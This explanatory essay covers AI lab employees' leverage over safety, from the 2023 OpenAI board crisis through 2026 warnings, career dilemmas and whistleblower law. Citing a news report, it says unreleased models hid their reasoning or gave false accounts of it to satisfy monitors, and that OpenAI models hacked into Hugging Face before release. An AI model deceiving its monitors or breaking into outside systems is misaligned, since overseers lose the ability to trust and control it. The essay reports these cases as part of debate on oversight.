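AI employees showed the most power in November 2023, when more than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. They had jobs waiting at Microsoft and the value of their shares to protect. Employees who demand more safety usually risk their income for a change that would reduce the company's earnings, and no rival promises to hire all of them if they lose. It is therefore easier for staff to oppose a board that restrains the company than to restrain the company themselves.

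How much of the company's work would stop if employees left mattered more than how many of them took part. The thousand who signed at Google in 2026 outnumbered OpenAI's whole staff in 2023, so numbers alone explain little. The size of the concession also mattered. Altman could renegotiate a few clauses and keep his Pentagon contract, whereas Google's petitioners wanted the company to give up classified work altogether.

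### Did Anthropic's founders do more by leaving?

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in 2020 with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that the founders wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. Amodei had given up on what Hirschman calls "voice", or trying to change an organization from inside. He later said in a podcast that it is "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision".

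Anthropic's founders gained the control that safety staff at OpenAI lacked. The company published a safety policy in September 2023, before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had one, and refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. It also gave researchers like Leike somewhere else to go, which should make a threat to leave OpenAI more credible. The founders probably could not have achieved any of this as employees.

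OpenAI lost several of its most senior safety-minded people three years before its board tried to dismiss Altman. If they had stayed, the board might have had allies among the staff, or a successor to Altman whom employees would accept. They might equally have lost the argument and left later with less influence. The superalignment team's experience suggests that outcome was quite likely.

Critics think leaving OpenAI did more harm because it created another strong competitor. The campaigner Remmelt Ellen argued in 2025 that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as "moderate accelerationists" by scaling up models first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Anthropic showed some restraint at the start. It had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, and OpenAI started the race by releasing ChatGPT that November. Anthropic has since been a leader in that race. Mills (2026) claims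 in *Scoop* that Altman and Google have to respond to each new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, and that an unreleased version recently proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Amodei answers that a successful, careful company can push its rivals to be more careful too. Safety policies did spread in this way, though Anthropic weakened its own in 2026. The net effect is hard to judge because nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. Leaving clearly gave the founders more say over one company's conduct than staying would have, but it is much less clear that it reduced the danger from the industry as a whole.

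### The warnings of 2026

By the summer of 2026 many senior people at the companies were publicly asking for a way to slow down. In July more than 1,000 employees signed a letter urging the US government to support international tools for pacing the automation of AI research. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Some of the signatories ran the companies, so this was hardly a revolt. They were asking the government to solve a problem that no company wanted to solve alone.

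Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, gave a blunter warning in September. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right.

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this,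 while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common these opinions are among thousands of employees. Outsiders can't examine the models either. But the companies did not deny the problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This second point is a good objection to the compromise some insiders favour, keeping the strongest models inside the companies. OpenAI's models, for example, hacked into Hugging Face before they were released.

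The report quickly reached Congress. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar saying that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the labs, has called such fears a distraction, though he also said that labs should close if their models prove unsafe (Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*).

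Six days after the report, Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continued. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

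Anthropic's spokesperson had mentioned a training delay in reply to Mills before employees talked to the press, so the delay can't easily be credited to those employees. Arguments inside the company may still have contributed, and so may the summer's accidents. A source told Axios, for *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that the Hugging Face attack had begun a broader shift in how the laboratories think about safety. After the attack, employees who had been warning of such an event would have been easier to believe.

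### Should people who fear AI work at these companies?

The best argument for joining is that employees can often examine the most dangerous models months before anyone else can test them, so they may be the only people who can spot a problem early. They also know how the models are trained and which safeguards would work in practice. Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger but has stayed to work on it. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help shape Claude's character, he wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined because he thought he could still improve the outcome.

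How much an employee improves a company depends on who would otherwise do the job. A company that can't hire a good safety researcher may hire a worse one or leave the post empty, so one person can make a difference. Work that makes models more capable is harder to defend, since the employee's main contribution is to speed up the development they fear. Even safety work can speed it up. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, which later made ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use.

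Pay in company shares gives employees a reason to play down bad news. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price in early trading on the day of the Axios report. Whether or not the report caused the fall, employees who held shares could see what a safety scandal might cost them. Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Employees who have pledged their shares to charity have less at stake personally, but they may still want their charities to get as much as possible.

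People's views can also shift gradually towards those of their colleagues. This is hard to notice, because giving in to a group and learning from it can feel similar. Turner defines a principle as something people commit to in advance "so that you can't talk yourself out of it later". An employee could apply this before starting work by writing down what would make them resign and giving the list to a friend outside the company. Such a list has the faults of any bright line, but the employee would at least have to explain a change of mind to the friend.

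Respected employees also lend a company credibility. Anthropic's staff answered critics by pointing to the company's old promise to pause, and had to defend themselves when the company dropped it. Turner criticizes colleagues who signed the pledge on autonomous weapons but stayed at Google after the Pentagon deal. He thinks they taught everyone that safety-minded people will not act even when a company crosses the limit they set most clearly. Liguori objects to the emphasis on rogue AI because she thinks it distracts from what executives are choosing to do now.

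These objections are strongest against people who expect to have influence later but have no particular decision they could affect. They are less persuasive against someone who could afford to resign, is free to say why, and does safety work that outsiders can't do.

### What protects employees who speak out?

Employees' freedom to criticise a company after leaving can be unclear, as DeepMind's British staff recently found. Some of their contracts barred them from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who resigned in October over Google's military work, says he formally objected to the clause in September and nothing changed. On 21 October, Liguori told the BBC about the clause and Kirsch published its text. On 30 October, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce it against people who leave. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers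 Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Google has since removed the lifelong part for new employees but has not amended existing contracts.

OpenAI also backed down in 2024. It had threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and it dropped the threat after Vox published the terms. In both cases, public exposure quickly achieved what private objections had not.

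Several laws now protect some disclosures:

- In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show something such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety.

- California's SB 53 forbids the developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer may have to rely on California's general law, which mainly protects reports of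 illegal conduct.

- In the European Union, the general law on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press.

- American securities law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November, this could cover someone who reports that the company has misled investors about safety.

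The main gap is conduct that is dangerous but legal. An employee who thinks that a lawful military contract is wrong, or that a model is too risky to train, may have no breach to report. British and Californian law also allow for reports of danger, but the employee may have to persuade a court that the belief was reasonable, perhaps about a model the court has never seen. Many people will not want to risk their careers on that, which helps explain why the employees who spoke to Axios in November did so anonymously.
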